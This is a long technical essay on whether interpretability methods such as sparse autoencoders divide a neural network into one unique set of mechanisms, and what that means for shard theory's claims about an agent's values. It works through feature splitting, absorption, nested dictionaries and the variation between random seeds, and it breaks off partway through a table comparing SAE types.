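# Whether interpretability methods divide a neural network into one unique set of mechanisms

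## Shards, mechanisms and what a canonical decomposition would be

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by dividing the network into parts and working out what each part does and how the parts connect. They have several methods for doing this, which produce different parts. It is unsettled whether one of these divisions is correct, or whether a correct division exists. The question matters especially to shard theory, a research programme in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend). Shard theory's central claim is that a trained agent's values come in separate parts.

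Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out the theory in 2022, in an AI Alignment Forum essay about how human values form. They define a shard as the "contextually activated computations" in a learner that trace back to similar reinforcement events in its past. In a reinforcement event, a reward changes the learner so that the computation that led to the reward becomes more likely to run again. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), uses friendship as an example. A person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward centre activates, and the thoughts that led to the smile (deciding to visit the friend, telling a joke) grow stronger. The next time the friend is nearby, those thoughts push the person towards spending time with the friend again, and this influence is a friendship-shard.

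The theory also covers artificial agents. Reinforcement learning produces a policy, a mapping from observations to actions or action probabilities, and in current systems a neural network usually computes it. On the Alignment Forum's wiki, Udell and Noosphere89 describe shards as computations inside such a network that steer behaviour only in some contexts. Circuits, which are subsets of the network's components and connections, implement the shards, and reward strengthens those circuits.

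The definition does not specify where one shard ends and the next begins. Suppose the person in the example has made two friends, Anna and Ben, smile, sometimes by visiting and sometimes by joking. If all of these events count as similar, there is one friendship-shard. If only events with the same friend count as similar, there is an Anna-shard and a Ben-shard. If only events with the same activity count, there is a visiting-shard and a joking-shard. If events must share both friend and activity, there are four shards. The phrase "contextually activated" does not settle the matter, because any context can be divided into narrower ones. These divisions differ partly in grain, meaning how finely they cut, and partly in where they put the boundaries. Dividing by friend and dividing by activity both give two shards, but the boundaries cross each other.

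A theorist who uses shards only as a manner of speaking can leave open how to divide a network into them. That is harder once the theory makes claims about how shards interact. Udell and Noosphere89 suggest that the shards of a large network may be sophisticated enough to model as players negotiating with one another, and use this to explain why people act against their own resolutions. A negotiation between two players can end differently from one among four, so if the number of players depends on how the analyst divides the network, the prediction may depend on it too.

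### Weights, activations and features

The network itself is the obvious place to look for boundaries between mechanisms. A neural network is a chain of layers. In the simplest case, a layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix, and applies a fixed nonlinear function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The numbers in the matrices, called weights or parameters, are set during training and then stay fixed. The lists of numbers passed between layers, called activations, depend on the input.

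Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use "mechanisms" to mean whatever a network uses to get from its input to its output. They try to assume little about what a mechanism is, but they do assume that a typical network does not use all of its mechanisms, or not all to the same extent, on every input. Without that assumption, there would be no separable parts to find. A mechanism here is therefore a part of the computation that does a distinguishable job and is in use on some inputs and idle on others. A shard would then be a mechanism, or a group of them, that influences decisions and was formed by similar past reinforcement events. Shard theory therefore depends on the same assumption, which could be false. A network might be one tangled circuit in which each reward adjusts nearly everything a little, in which case it would contain no shards.

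Even if the parts exist, they aren't obvious. Single neurons (individual entries in a list of activations) and whole layers often don't correspond to any one intelligible job. The network's weights don't divide into obvious parts either because, as Bushnaq and colleagues point out, together they form a single vector, which is one point in a space with as many dimensions as there are weights.

Researchers usually divide activations into features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, for instance that a passage is in French. Nelson Elhage and colleagues, in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), treat features as directions in the space of activations, with the activation vector extending further in a direction the more strongly the property is present. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several things that researchers call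 a feature, including a single neuron, a direction, and an entry in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (a model that learns to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a long list). Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, explain part of this confusion using a distinction that philosophers draw between the content of a representation, such as French text, and its vehicle, the internal item that carries the content. It is safest to use "feature" for the content and to treat the direction as a hypothesis about the vehicle, because two analysts could agree on every property that a network represents and still disagree about which directions carry them.

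If a network represents no more features than its activations have dimensions, every feature can have a direction at right angles to all the others. Beyond that number, some features have to overlap, an arrangement called superposition. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) states this threshold for the toy network that Elhage and colleagues introduced.

The toy network multiplies a list of feature strengths $x$ by a matrix $W$ to get a shorter list $h = Wx$, then tries to recover $x$ as $\text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$. For example, take three features, two dimensions and $b = 0$, and let the columns of $W$ be three vectors of length one, 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the entries of $W^\top h$ are 1, −½ and −½. ReLU sets the negative entries to zero, so the network recovers the input exactly. When the first two features are both active at strength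 1, the entries are ½, ½ and −1, so both features come back at half strength. The arrangement works well as long as features seldom occur together.

It also makes activations ambiguous. The three directions sum to zero, so adding the same amount of all three changes nothing. "Feature 1 at strength 1" and "feature 1 at strength 2, with features 2 and 3 at strength 1" describe the same point, so the analyst can't choose between them from the activation vector alone. Methods that look for sparse descriptions choose the one with fewer active features, which seems sensible but is the analyst's assumption. In a real network, the analyst also has to find the directions, which were given in this example.

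To test whether a candidate part matters, researchers ablate it, which means removing it or replacing it with something uninformative, and see whether the output changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates causal relevance from causal role. An ablation can show that the behaviour depends on a part but leave open several accounts of what the part does. The rest of the network may also partly compensate for the loss. Ablation is therefore good at eliminating bad decompositions, but it may leave more than one candidate.

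### Canonical and useful

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique (it has no variants), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They treat such a set as a hypothetical ideal. Their experiments with sparse autoencoders of different sizes are evidence against the method's ability to find one, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist.

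Prime factorization meets this ideal. The prime factors of 12 are 2, 2 and 3. Their product is 12, none of them can be factored further, and no other list of primes has that product, apart from reorderings. If we require only two whole numbers greater than one whose product is 12, there are two answers, 2 × 6 and 3 × 4. Both are complete, but neither is atomic, because 6 and 4 can be factored further. Whether the answer is unique therefore depends on what we require of the factors. Statisticians call a problem identifiable when the stated criteria and the data allow only one answer, apart from relabelling the parts.

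A decomposition of a network can be accurate without being unique, just as 12 is 3 × 4 but also 2 × 6. It is accurate if its parts add up to the network and ablating them has the predicted effects, and more than one decomposition can meet that standard. Leask and colleagues make the same point about sparse autoencoders, which they think may still be useful, and they advise researchers to choose a dictionary size that suits the task.

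Williams and colleagues go further and question the ideal itself. They call it the assumption of the "One True Decomposition" and find it in the field's talk of "true" features and of carving networks at their joints. Biologists work without this assumption. They may study an organism, an organ, a cell or a reaction between molecules, and each of these is a mechanism within a larger one. No level is the only correct one, and which one matters depends on what the biologist wants to explain. Williams and colleagues would judge decompositions of neural networks by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention. On that view, it is not a problem that one broad part in a coarse decomposition becomes several narrow parts in a finer one.

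This seems right about grain. Organs contain cells, and someone who has the finer description can recover the coarser one by grouping. It works less well where divisions cross, as the division by friend and the division by activity do, because neither contains the other. A pluralist can accept both, each for its own purpose, and Williams and colleagues do allow for cross-cutting models. But this would considerably weaken shard theory's claims, because "this policy contains a shard for pleasing Anna" and "this policy contains four shards" would then be true only relative to a purpose. That may not matter to an engineer who wants to remove one unwanted behaviour, but someone who wants to know which values an agent has, and which would prevail in a conflict, needs boundaries that do not depend on the question being asked.

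### One matrix, infinitely many decompositions

A decomposition can be complete and have the simplest possible parts without being unique. The smallest example uses a 2 × 2 matrix. A rank-one matrix is a column vector times a row vector, $uv^\top$. It performs the simplest operation a matrix can, which is to measure how far the input extends in the direction $v$ and write the result along the direction $u$. The example resembles actual practice, since Bushnaq and colleagues split the weight matrices of a language model into rank-one matrices.

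Take the identity matrix, which passes two numbers through unchanged. For any angle $\theta$, let $u = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ and $v = (-\sin\theta, \cos\theta)$, two vectors of length one at right angles to each other (an orthonormal basis). Then

$$
uu^\top + vv^\top =
\begin{pmatrix} \cos^2\theta & \cos\theta\sin\theta \\ \cos\theta\sin\theta & \sin^2\theta \end{pmatrix}
+
\begin{pmatrix} \sin^2\theta & -\cos\theta\sin\theta \\ -\cos\theta\sin\theta & \cos^2\theta \end{pmatrix}
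=
\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.
$$

Every angle from 0 up to, but not including, 90 degrees gives a different pair of pieces. At 0 degrees one piece copies the first number and the other copies the second. At 45 degrees one piece carries what the two numbers have in common and the other carries their difference. Given the input (3, 1), the pair at 0 degrees produces (3, 0) and (0, 1), and the pair at 45 degrees produces (2, 2) and (1, −1). Both add up to (3, 1), as they must on every input. No piece splits into anything of lower rank, since only the zero matrix has lower rank. Someone who asks which two mechanisms the matrix "really" contains has asked a question that the matrix cannot answer. (Without the demand for right angles there are more answers still, one for every pair of directions that do not lie on the same line.)

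Standard factorisations do not give the identity matrix a unique decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues liken their method to singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into rank-one pieces ordered by how much each one stretches its input. The pieces are unique when the stretches all differ, but the identity matrix stretches every direction equally, so any full set of perpendicular directions gives a valid decomposition.

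The inputs to the matrix and the operations after it can determine which pair to choose. Suppose the inputs only ever have the form (*a*, 0) or (0, *b*), and the analyst wants each input to use as few pieces as possible. The pair at 0 degrees is then the best choice, because it uses one piece per input and every other pair uses both. If the inputs are all of the form (*a*, *a*) or (*a*, −*a*), the pair at 45 degrees is best for the same reason. If the inputs point in all directions, nearly every input needs both pieces whatever the angle, so no pair is better than the others. A ReLU after the matrix would also favour the pair at 0 degrees, because it acts on each coordinate separately. Elhage and colleagues describe such cases as having a privileged basis.

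Two decompositions of one network can differ in the following ways, and all of them already appear in this small case.

- The order of the parts may differ. Listing $vv^\top$ before $uu^\top$ changes nothing, and neither does replacing $u$ with $-u$. These differences are harmless, and no sensible standard of uniqueness counts them.
- The random seed may differ. Most methods search for a decomposition from a random starting point. A search that asked only for two orthogonal pieces that sum to the identity matrix would stop at an angle that depended on where it began.
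- The number of parts may differ, because the analyst usually sets it or sets a limit on it. Half of each piece at 0 degrees and half of each piece at 45 degrees make four pieces that also sum to the identity matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues allow more pieces than a matrix has rows and columns for a good reason: mechanisms may operate on features in superposition.
- The data may differ, as with inputs along the axes and inputs along the diagonals.
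- The criterion may differ. One method may ask for few active parts, another for accurate reconstruction of the activations, another for the smallest subset that preserves a behaviour. Even the choice of what to decompose belongs here. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) notes that methods which go by the name "unsupervised", because they assume less, still assume something about which components deserve study.

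We can therefore test sparse autoencoders, methods that search for circuits, and methods that decompose the weights in the same way, by checking which of these differences each method removes. Agreement between seeds is the easiest to check, but two runs that share their data, criterion and number of parts may agree partly because of those shared choices, not just because they study the same network. Agreement between criteria would be much stronger evidence, but it is much harder to get. A defender of one method could instead argue for a particular criterion, much as we require the factors to be prime when we factor a whole number. The claim to a unique set of mechanisms would then be only as strong as the argument for that criterion.

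## Sparse autoencoders of different sizes

The analyst chooses how many entries a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can use to describe a network's activations, and changing that number changes what the entries represent. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found this in a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the architecture behind current language models. Their SAE with 512 entries had one for base64, an encoding that writes arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The SAE with 4,096 entries had three for base64: one fired mostly on letters, one on digits, and one on strings that decode to ordinary text. The SAE with 16,384 entries had many more, a pattern they called feature splitting.

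The split reflected something in the network. After a base64 digit, for example, the next token (the unit of text that a language model reads) is unlikely to be another digit, because the tokeniser would have merged the two, and the entry for digits lowers the probability of digits. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealised set of "true features", and that a smaller one describes roughly the same content less specifically. If so, a small dictionary is a summary of a large one, and choosing the right size matters less than it seems to. The results fitted this picture less neatly in one respect, which was that entries sometimes merged as well as split from one size to the next, so the refinement was not a tree.

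### How the loss favours narrow latents

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns a list of activations, $x$, into a list of $m$ numbers, most of them zero, and the decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

$$
f(x) = \sigma(W^{\text{enc}}x + b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{\text{dec}}f(x) + b^{\text{dec}}.
$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function such as ReLU that keeps every entry at zero or above. A latent is one entry of $f(x)$ together with the column of $W^{\text{dec}}$ that it multiplies, which is a direction in activation space. The number of latents, $m$, is the dictionary size. Training adjusts the matrices and the biases to reduce a loss with two main terms:

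$$
\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)).
$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity among the latents, and the analyst sets its weight, $\lambda$. Bricken and colleagues take $S$ to be the sum of the entries (an L1 penalty) and hold every decoder column at length one. Otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the entries and lengthening the columns. Some newer SAEs have no penalty and keep only the largest entries. A TopK SAE keeps $k$ of them on each input, and a BatchTopK SAE keeps an average of $k$ per input across a batch. For all of these SAEs, researchers report L0, the average number of latents active on an input.

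Neither term depends on what the rest of the network does with $x$. If two dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well, the one with the smaller sparsity term has the lower loss.

Leask and colleagues illustrate the consequence with colours and shapes. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes as six directions of length one, all at right angles to each other, and every input shows one coloured shape. A blue square is $x = c + s$, where $c$ is the direction for blue and $s$ the direction for square. A dictionary of six latents, one per colour and one per shape, rebuilds $x$ with two latents active at strength 1. A dictionary of nine latents, one per combination, rebuilds it with a single latent of direction $(c+s)/\sqrt{2}$ active at strength $\sqrt{2}$. L0 falls from 2 to 1, and the L1 penalty from 2 to about 1.41. Both dictionaries have zero error, so the larger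 one has the lower loss for any positive $\lambda$.

Yet the nine combination latents add no information, because the "blue square" latent is active exactly when "blue" and "square" would both have been. An SAE can learn combinations even if colour and shape are uncorrelated and it doesn't have room for all nine. If the combinations are equally common, adding a "blue square" latent to the original six lowers L0 from 2 to about 1.89, and each further combination lowers it by another ninth. Spare latents therefore tend to go to combinations. *Tree SAE*, a 2026 proposal for training SAEs with an explicit hierarchy, likewise argues that a composed latent can match the reconstruction at a lower L0, and that this keeps an SAE from learning an atomic and unique set of latents.

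The finer dictionary also doesn't determine the coarser one. Someone who has only the nine latents can group them into three colours or three shapes. These groupings cut across each other, as do the divisions of the friendship-shard by friend and by activity. The nine latents are compatible with a network that handles colour and shape separately, and with one that has a separate mechanism for blue squares.

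### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues tested what larger dictionaries add. They trained eight SAEs on residual stream activations at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The residual stream is the running list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. All eight SAEs used 300 million tokens of web text and the same sparsity penalty.

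| Latents | L0 | Mean squared error |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

From 3,072 latents on, L0 barely changes while the error keeps falling. The improvement could come from new information or from a more efficient description of the old information, and the totals aren't enough to distinguish the two.

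Leask and colleagues developed a method called stitching to separate them. An SAE's output is a sum of contributions, one per latent, so an analyst can add a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one trained on the same activations. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent carries information the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information and the sum now counts it twice. They call such a latent a reconstruction latent, and the analyst should use it to replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE.

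Testing every combination of latents would take too much computation, so the experiment used cosine similarity to sort them. This measure is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A latent counted as novel if its similarity to the closest match in the smaller SAE fell below a threshold, 0.7 for GPT-2. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. Adding the novel latents to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%, which closed a little over half of the gap between the two SAEs' errors. One novel latent fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours have a similarity of only about 0.3. When this latent is active, the smaller SAE's error is 0.59 higher than when it is inactive, about twice the rise for the larger SAE.

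Leask and colleagues moved step by step from 768 latents to 12,288 by first adding novel latents and then swapping groups of reconstruction latents. The additions raised L0 and the swaps nearly always lowered it, as the colour and shape example would suggest. They repeated the procedure on two SAEs, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, for Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. For these SAEs, the threshold that separated helpful additions from harmful ones was 0.4.

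The novel latents show that smaller SAEs miss some things altogether, which counts against the idea that a small dictionary covers everything coarsely. They don't refute the 2023 conjecture about an unlimited dictionary, since a large enough dictionary could be complete even if a small one is not.

The counts are less firm than they look because Leask and colleagues chose both thresholds after looking at the data. The thresholds also differ, so a latent whose best match has a similarity of 0.5 would be novel in GPT-2 but a reconstruction latent in Gemma. Another limitation is that the cosine similarity used here compares latents' decoder directions, not when they fire. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove that two latents can have identical decoder directions and never fire together, or perpendicular directions and always fire in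 proportion, even when both SAEs reconstruct perfectly. For example, if a broad latent splits into three equally strong ones that share its direction but fire on separate inputs, each has a decoder similarity of 1 to the parent but an activation similarity of only about 0.58.

In GPT-2, Leask and colleagues found that the two measures mostly agreed above a decoder similarity of 0.5, where one accounted for 87% of the variance in the other. They checked only this range, and many novel latents fall below it, so the result supports the matches more than the novel latents. The case for incompleteness doesn't depend on the exact threshold, though, because adding dissimilar latents reduced the error. At the 0.7 threshold, 94% of latents counted as shared when the two SAEs had the same size, so size accounts for much of the difference here. However, Suvorikova and colleagues cite work in which identically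 trained SAEs learned different features.

### Taking latents apart

Some reconstruction latents closely matched several latents in the smaller SAE, as we would expect if "blue" and "square" had combined into "blue square". If larger SAEs contain such sums, another SAE should be able to separate them into their parts. An SAE trained on the nine combined directions from the example, with two active latents allowed for each, could rebuild all nine from three colour latents and three shape latents.

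Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE on the decoder directions of the GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE learned to rebuild each direction from about four of its 2,304 meta-latents. In the best-known result, a latent for Albert Einstein broke up into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system broke up into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

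These decompositions matter for whether latents are atomic, because a latent that is a sum of other meaningful directions is not a smallest part. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the nearest direction from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction became only slightly worse. Latents in the large dictionary therefore seem to be at least partly combinations of latents in a small one.

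The meta-SAE explained only 55.47% of the variance in the large SAE's decoder directions. For Einstein, the remainder might be noise, further components that the six meta-latents left out, or a direction specific to Einstein that doesn't break up at all. If it is the last of these, the latent is a distinct part that lies near related ones. Bricken and colleagues had already suggested that related features lie close together because they have similar effects on the network's output. Shared directions would then show that the latents are similar, not that they are made of smaller parts.

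The meta-latents were meaningful enough to identify the latents they came from. Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, the descriptions of the meta-latents active on a given latent and asked it to pick that latent's description from five options. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The test was fairly easy because the four wrong options described random latents, which would usually have concerned unrelated subjects. The meta-SAE is also an SAE with a chosen size and sparsity, so its latents aren't guaranteed to be atomic. The experiment is good evidence that many latents in large SAEs have internal structure, but it doesn't establish what the smallest parts are.

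A defender of the 2023 conjecture could reply that the dictionaries were still too small. Leask and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs. But theory suggests that size would not help. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that as a dictionary widens, the best solution keeps refining until every ray of data (all the points lying in one direction from the bias) has a latent of its own. The triangle inequality gives the main reason. Leaving out the bias, if a reconstruction $\hat{x}$ uses latents of strength $z_i \geq 0$ and unit directions $w_i$, then

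$$
\sum_i z_i \;\geq\; \Big\lVert \sum_i z_i w_i \Big\rVert = \lVert \hat{x}\rVert,
$$

with equality only if all the active directions coincide. The cheapest way to write any reconstruction is thus a single latent pointing straight at it. With unlimited latents, the dictionary becomes a catalogue of the data, which is complete but says nothing about the parts from which the network built those activations.

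Dorrell analyses the ideal minimum of the L1 loss, ignoring the limits of a real encoder, and no practical SAE is close to the width in that analysis. The evidence is disputed for the sizes that people do train. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) reports that sufficiently large SAEs recover both parent and child features. But the conjecture was about an unlimited dictionary, which seems unlikely to recover true features under the standard loss.

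### Latents with holes

An SAE with the right number of latents can still fail to recover the true features. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, built a toy dataset from four features at right angles and trained an SAE with exactly four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made feature 1 occur only when feature 0 did, as "is a comma" occurs only with "is a punctuation mark". The latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 took on the sum of both directions.

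This is called feature absorption, and it results from the same incentive as in the blue squares example. When the general and specific features occur together, using a separate latent for each adds two to L0, while using one latent for their sum adds one. The reconstruction is perfect either way. The general latent still fires when the general feature occurs without the specific one, so it looks like a reliable detector until someone tests it on an input with both.

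Chanin and colleagues found such an exception in one of the SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. One latent appeared to track tokens that begin with the letter S, but it didn't fire on "short", where a latent for the word "short" fired instead. They had separately located a "starts with S" direction using a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations. The "short" latent's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe direction as the main latent's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of that direction. Ablating the "short" latent had a large effect on the model's ability to name the first letter, but no significant effect once they had removed the "starts with S" component from the latent. The model was therefore using spelling information from a latent whose label has nothing to do with spelling.

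They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, hundreds in all, and conclude that changing the size or sparsity is unlikely to remove it. Dorrell's analysis explains why absorption persists. In an optimal dictionary, no latent is active only when another is, so a general latent cannot stay intact alongside a more specific one that depends on it. Dorrell sensibly concludes that splitting is not evidence that the network lacks hierarchies, because the method would split them anyway.

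A general latent can also win out over its children. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider a parent such as fruit with several children (apple, banana, pear), and ask when a single family direction is cheaper than a latent for each child. (They also call this absorption, though here the children disappear into the parent.) With $k$ children active, separate latents cost $k\lambda$ under a penalty on L0. The single direction costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $k\alpha^2$, where $\alpha$ measures how far each child departs from the family direction. The two are equal at

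$$
\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1},
$$

and above that value the single direction is cheaper. With three children active, the switch comes at $\lambda = 1.5\alpha^2$. On synthetic data, the formula predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 settings that Zhang and colleagues tried. The switch matters here because the analyst chooses $\lambda$. Two analysts with the same network and the same data could find one fruit mechanism or three and both have minimised their loss correctly.

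### Nested dictionaries

If the standard loss won't keep general and specific latents together, researchers can change the loss. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several dictionaries inside one another, like Russian dolls. The latents have a fixed order. The first $m_1$ must rebuild the input without help, then the first $m_2$ must, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up the errors:

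$$
\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in M} \big\lVert x - \big(W^{\text{dec}}_{1:m} f_{1:m}(x) + b^{\text{dec}}\big) \big\rVert^2,
$$

plus a small auxiliary term. In their main experiment, on Gemma 2 2B, $M$ contains the sizes 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536, and BatchTopK keeps the latents sparse.

The extra terms penalize absorption, which a standard SAE's loss does not. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length one, the first with a latent in the smallest dictionary and the second with a latent that only the larger dictionaries include. If the general latent doesn't fire on "short", the full dictionary can still rebuild the input perfectly, but the smallest dictionary's squared error rises from 1 to 2.

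Matryoshka SAEs greatly reduced absorption, the problem they were designed to address. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE used an average of one latent per letter to represent first-letter information, while the ordinary SAE used three. Meta-SAEs explained 42% of the variance in the decoder directions of the largest Matryoshka dictionary tested this way and 55% for its ordinary counterpart, so the Matryoshka latents had less in common. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE's latent for female words had stopped firing on "Lily" and "Sue" because each name had its own latent. The Matryoshka SAE also had latents for the names, but its general latent still fired on them.

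The Matryoshka SAEs were less accurate, explaining 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. Their results on models that play only chess or Othello are a more serious concern. Researchers can say in advance which features of the board a good dictionary should find in these models, but the Matryoshka SAEs did no better than the others at this, and did somewhat worse when many latents were active. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that this is because the chess model's activations have only 512 dimensions, and they give more weight to the language model results. They may be right, but the gains on Gemma are largely in isolating concepts that people chose to look for, such as first letters, and the network may not divide its own work in the same way.

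A Matryoshka SAE keeps features at several levels of detail. This removes part of the problem, because an analyst no longer has to give up "female words" to get "Lily". But Bussmann and colleagues set the five dictionary sizes by hand. With three nested dictionaries, absorption got worse and the match to the original model's predictions improved. With ten, absorption improved slightly, but the match to the predictions and the interpretability of the latents got worse. They chose five as a reasonable balance and say the exact number isn't critical. That is fine for a practical tool, but it doesn't show that a network has five levels.

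Nesting also suits hierarchies better than crossed divisions, such as colour and shape. If colours and shapes are equally common and equally strong, then for every solution that puts colours in the smallest dictionary, another with the same loss puts shapes there, because the objective only measures how well each prefix rebuilds the activations. *SAE++* (2026) makes a related criticism, using a simplified linear version of the loss to argue that a prefix can reconstruct activations well without capturing a meaningful level of concepts. *C$^{2}$R* (2026) objects that no clear theory explains why nesting should fix the problem with sparsity, and proposes penalising redundant activity among latents directly.

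Nesting doesn't make the latents reproducible either. In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) trained a Matryoshka SAE repeatedly to find a stable core of latents. After each round, they selected the latents that contributed most to the language model's predictions, copied their encoder directions into the next SAE, froze those directions, and reinitialized everything else. After seven rounds with about 65,000 latents, 197 were in the selected core in both of the last two rounds.

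That core is small, and the procedure helped preserve it, because a frozen direction is always available in the next round. But availability doesn't fully explain the result, since the SAE kept using the 197 and learned to stop using random directions that were frozen instead. The amount of carry-over also depended on the sparsity target. There was little at targets of 20 to 80 active latents and a good deal at 160 and 320, while at 640 the training could collapse. Because the recurring latents appear only at some sparsity settings, they are better evidence that those directions are useful than that they form a unique list.

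### Choosing a size for the task

Leask and colleagues advise choosing a dictionary size to suit the task, which in practice means trying several. Their benchmarks show why they don't recommend a particular size. When they used the single best latent to classify text in eight datasets, accuracy didn't rise or fall steadily with dictionary size, and the pattern varied between datasets. When they ablated latents to remove one concept while leaving others intact, larger dictionaries tended to do worse, but not with every increase in size.

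Accepting the advice means giving up the claim that the number of latents is a fact about the network. The table of GPT-2 SAEs shows no natural stopping point, since the error falls with every doubling. If a method's number of parts levelled off when the analyst allowed more, that number would more plausibly be a fact about the network, and Bushnaq and colleagues report something of this kind for their decomposition of weights. The advice doesn't imply that latents are arbitrary, since the base64 latents still predict different next tokens and ablating the "short" latent still damages spelling.

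It also assumes that the task comes with a score for comparing sizes, as text classification and concept removal do. There is no such score for counting the shards in a policy, because the correct number is what the researcher is trying to find out.

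## Sparse autoencoders trained from different random seeds

Sparse autoencoders trained with the same dictionary size, sparsity and data can still learn different latents if their random seeds differ. The seed is unrelated to the network under study, so a latent that appears under one seed but not others is at least partly a product of the method.

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how common such latents are by training SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changing only the seed. The first pair were TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each. The activations came from the sixth feedforward block (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, run on 8 billion tokens of text.

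### Matching latents across runs

An SAE's latents have no inherent order, so Paulo and Belrose had to pair up the latents of the two SAEs before comparing them. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which takes the similarity between every latent in one SAE and every latent in the other and finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. A latent is sometimes paired with its second-best match because pairing its best match with another latent raises the total.

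Paulo and Belrose ran the matching algorithm once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. A similarity of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, which is much closer than chance would produce, because two random directions in 768 dimensions are nearly always within a few degrees of perpendicular. According to a blog post from EleutherAI, where Paulo and Belrose work, this threshold excludes over 99% of the latents whose two pairings disagree.

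By this definition, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. The post had given 53% for a pair with the same model, layer, size and amount of data, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs. About 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight, and the trend suggested that some would still have none however many seeds they added.

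The overlap fell as the dictionaries grew. Two SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on a feedforward block of Meta's Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents. The overlap also fell when more latents could be active at once, and it rose with longer training. In Pythia, the overlap was similar across the middle layers but lower in the earliest layers and the last layer.

The effect of size fits poorly with the 2023 conjecture that ever larger dictionaries approach one list of true features, since larger SAEs should then agree more. The conjecture could still hold if a small dictionary contains mostly common features, which every run finds, and a larger one adds a few of the many rare features, with a different few in each run. The latents that fired least often did lack counterparts, but some unshared latents fired more often than the shared ones, so rarity can't be the whole explanation.

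### ReLU and TopK

Earlier studies found more agreement between seeds. Leask and colleagues found a high overlap between SAEs of the same size, and *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that training was robust to a change of seed, although it compared only two seeds. Those SAEs were smaller and used ReLU with an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose confirmed on GPT-2 that SAEs with an L1 penalty overlap more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity.

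Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, show what the extra agreement costs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and estimated how often each latent reappears under a new seed. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. They also compared other types of SAE:

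| SAE | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
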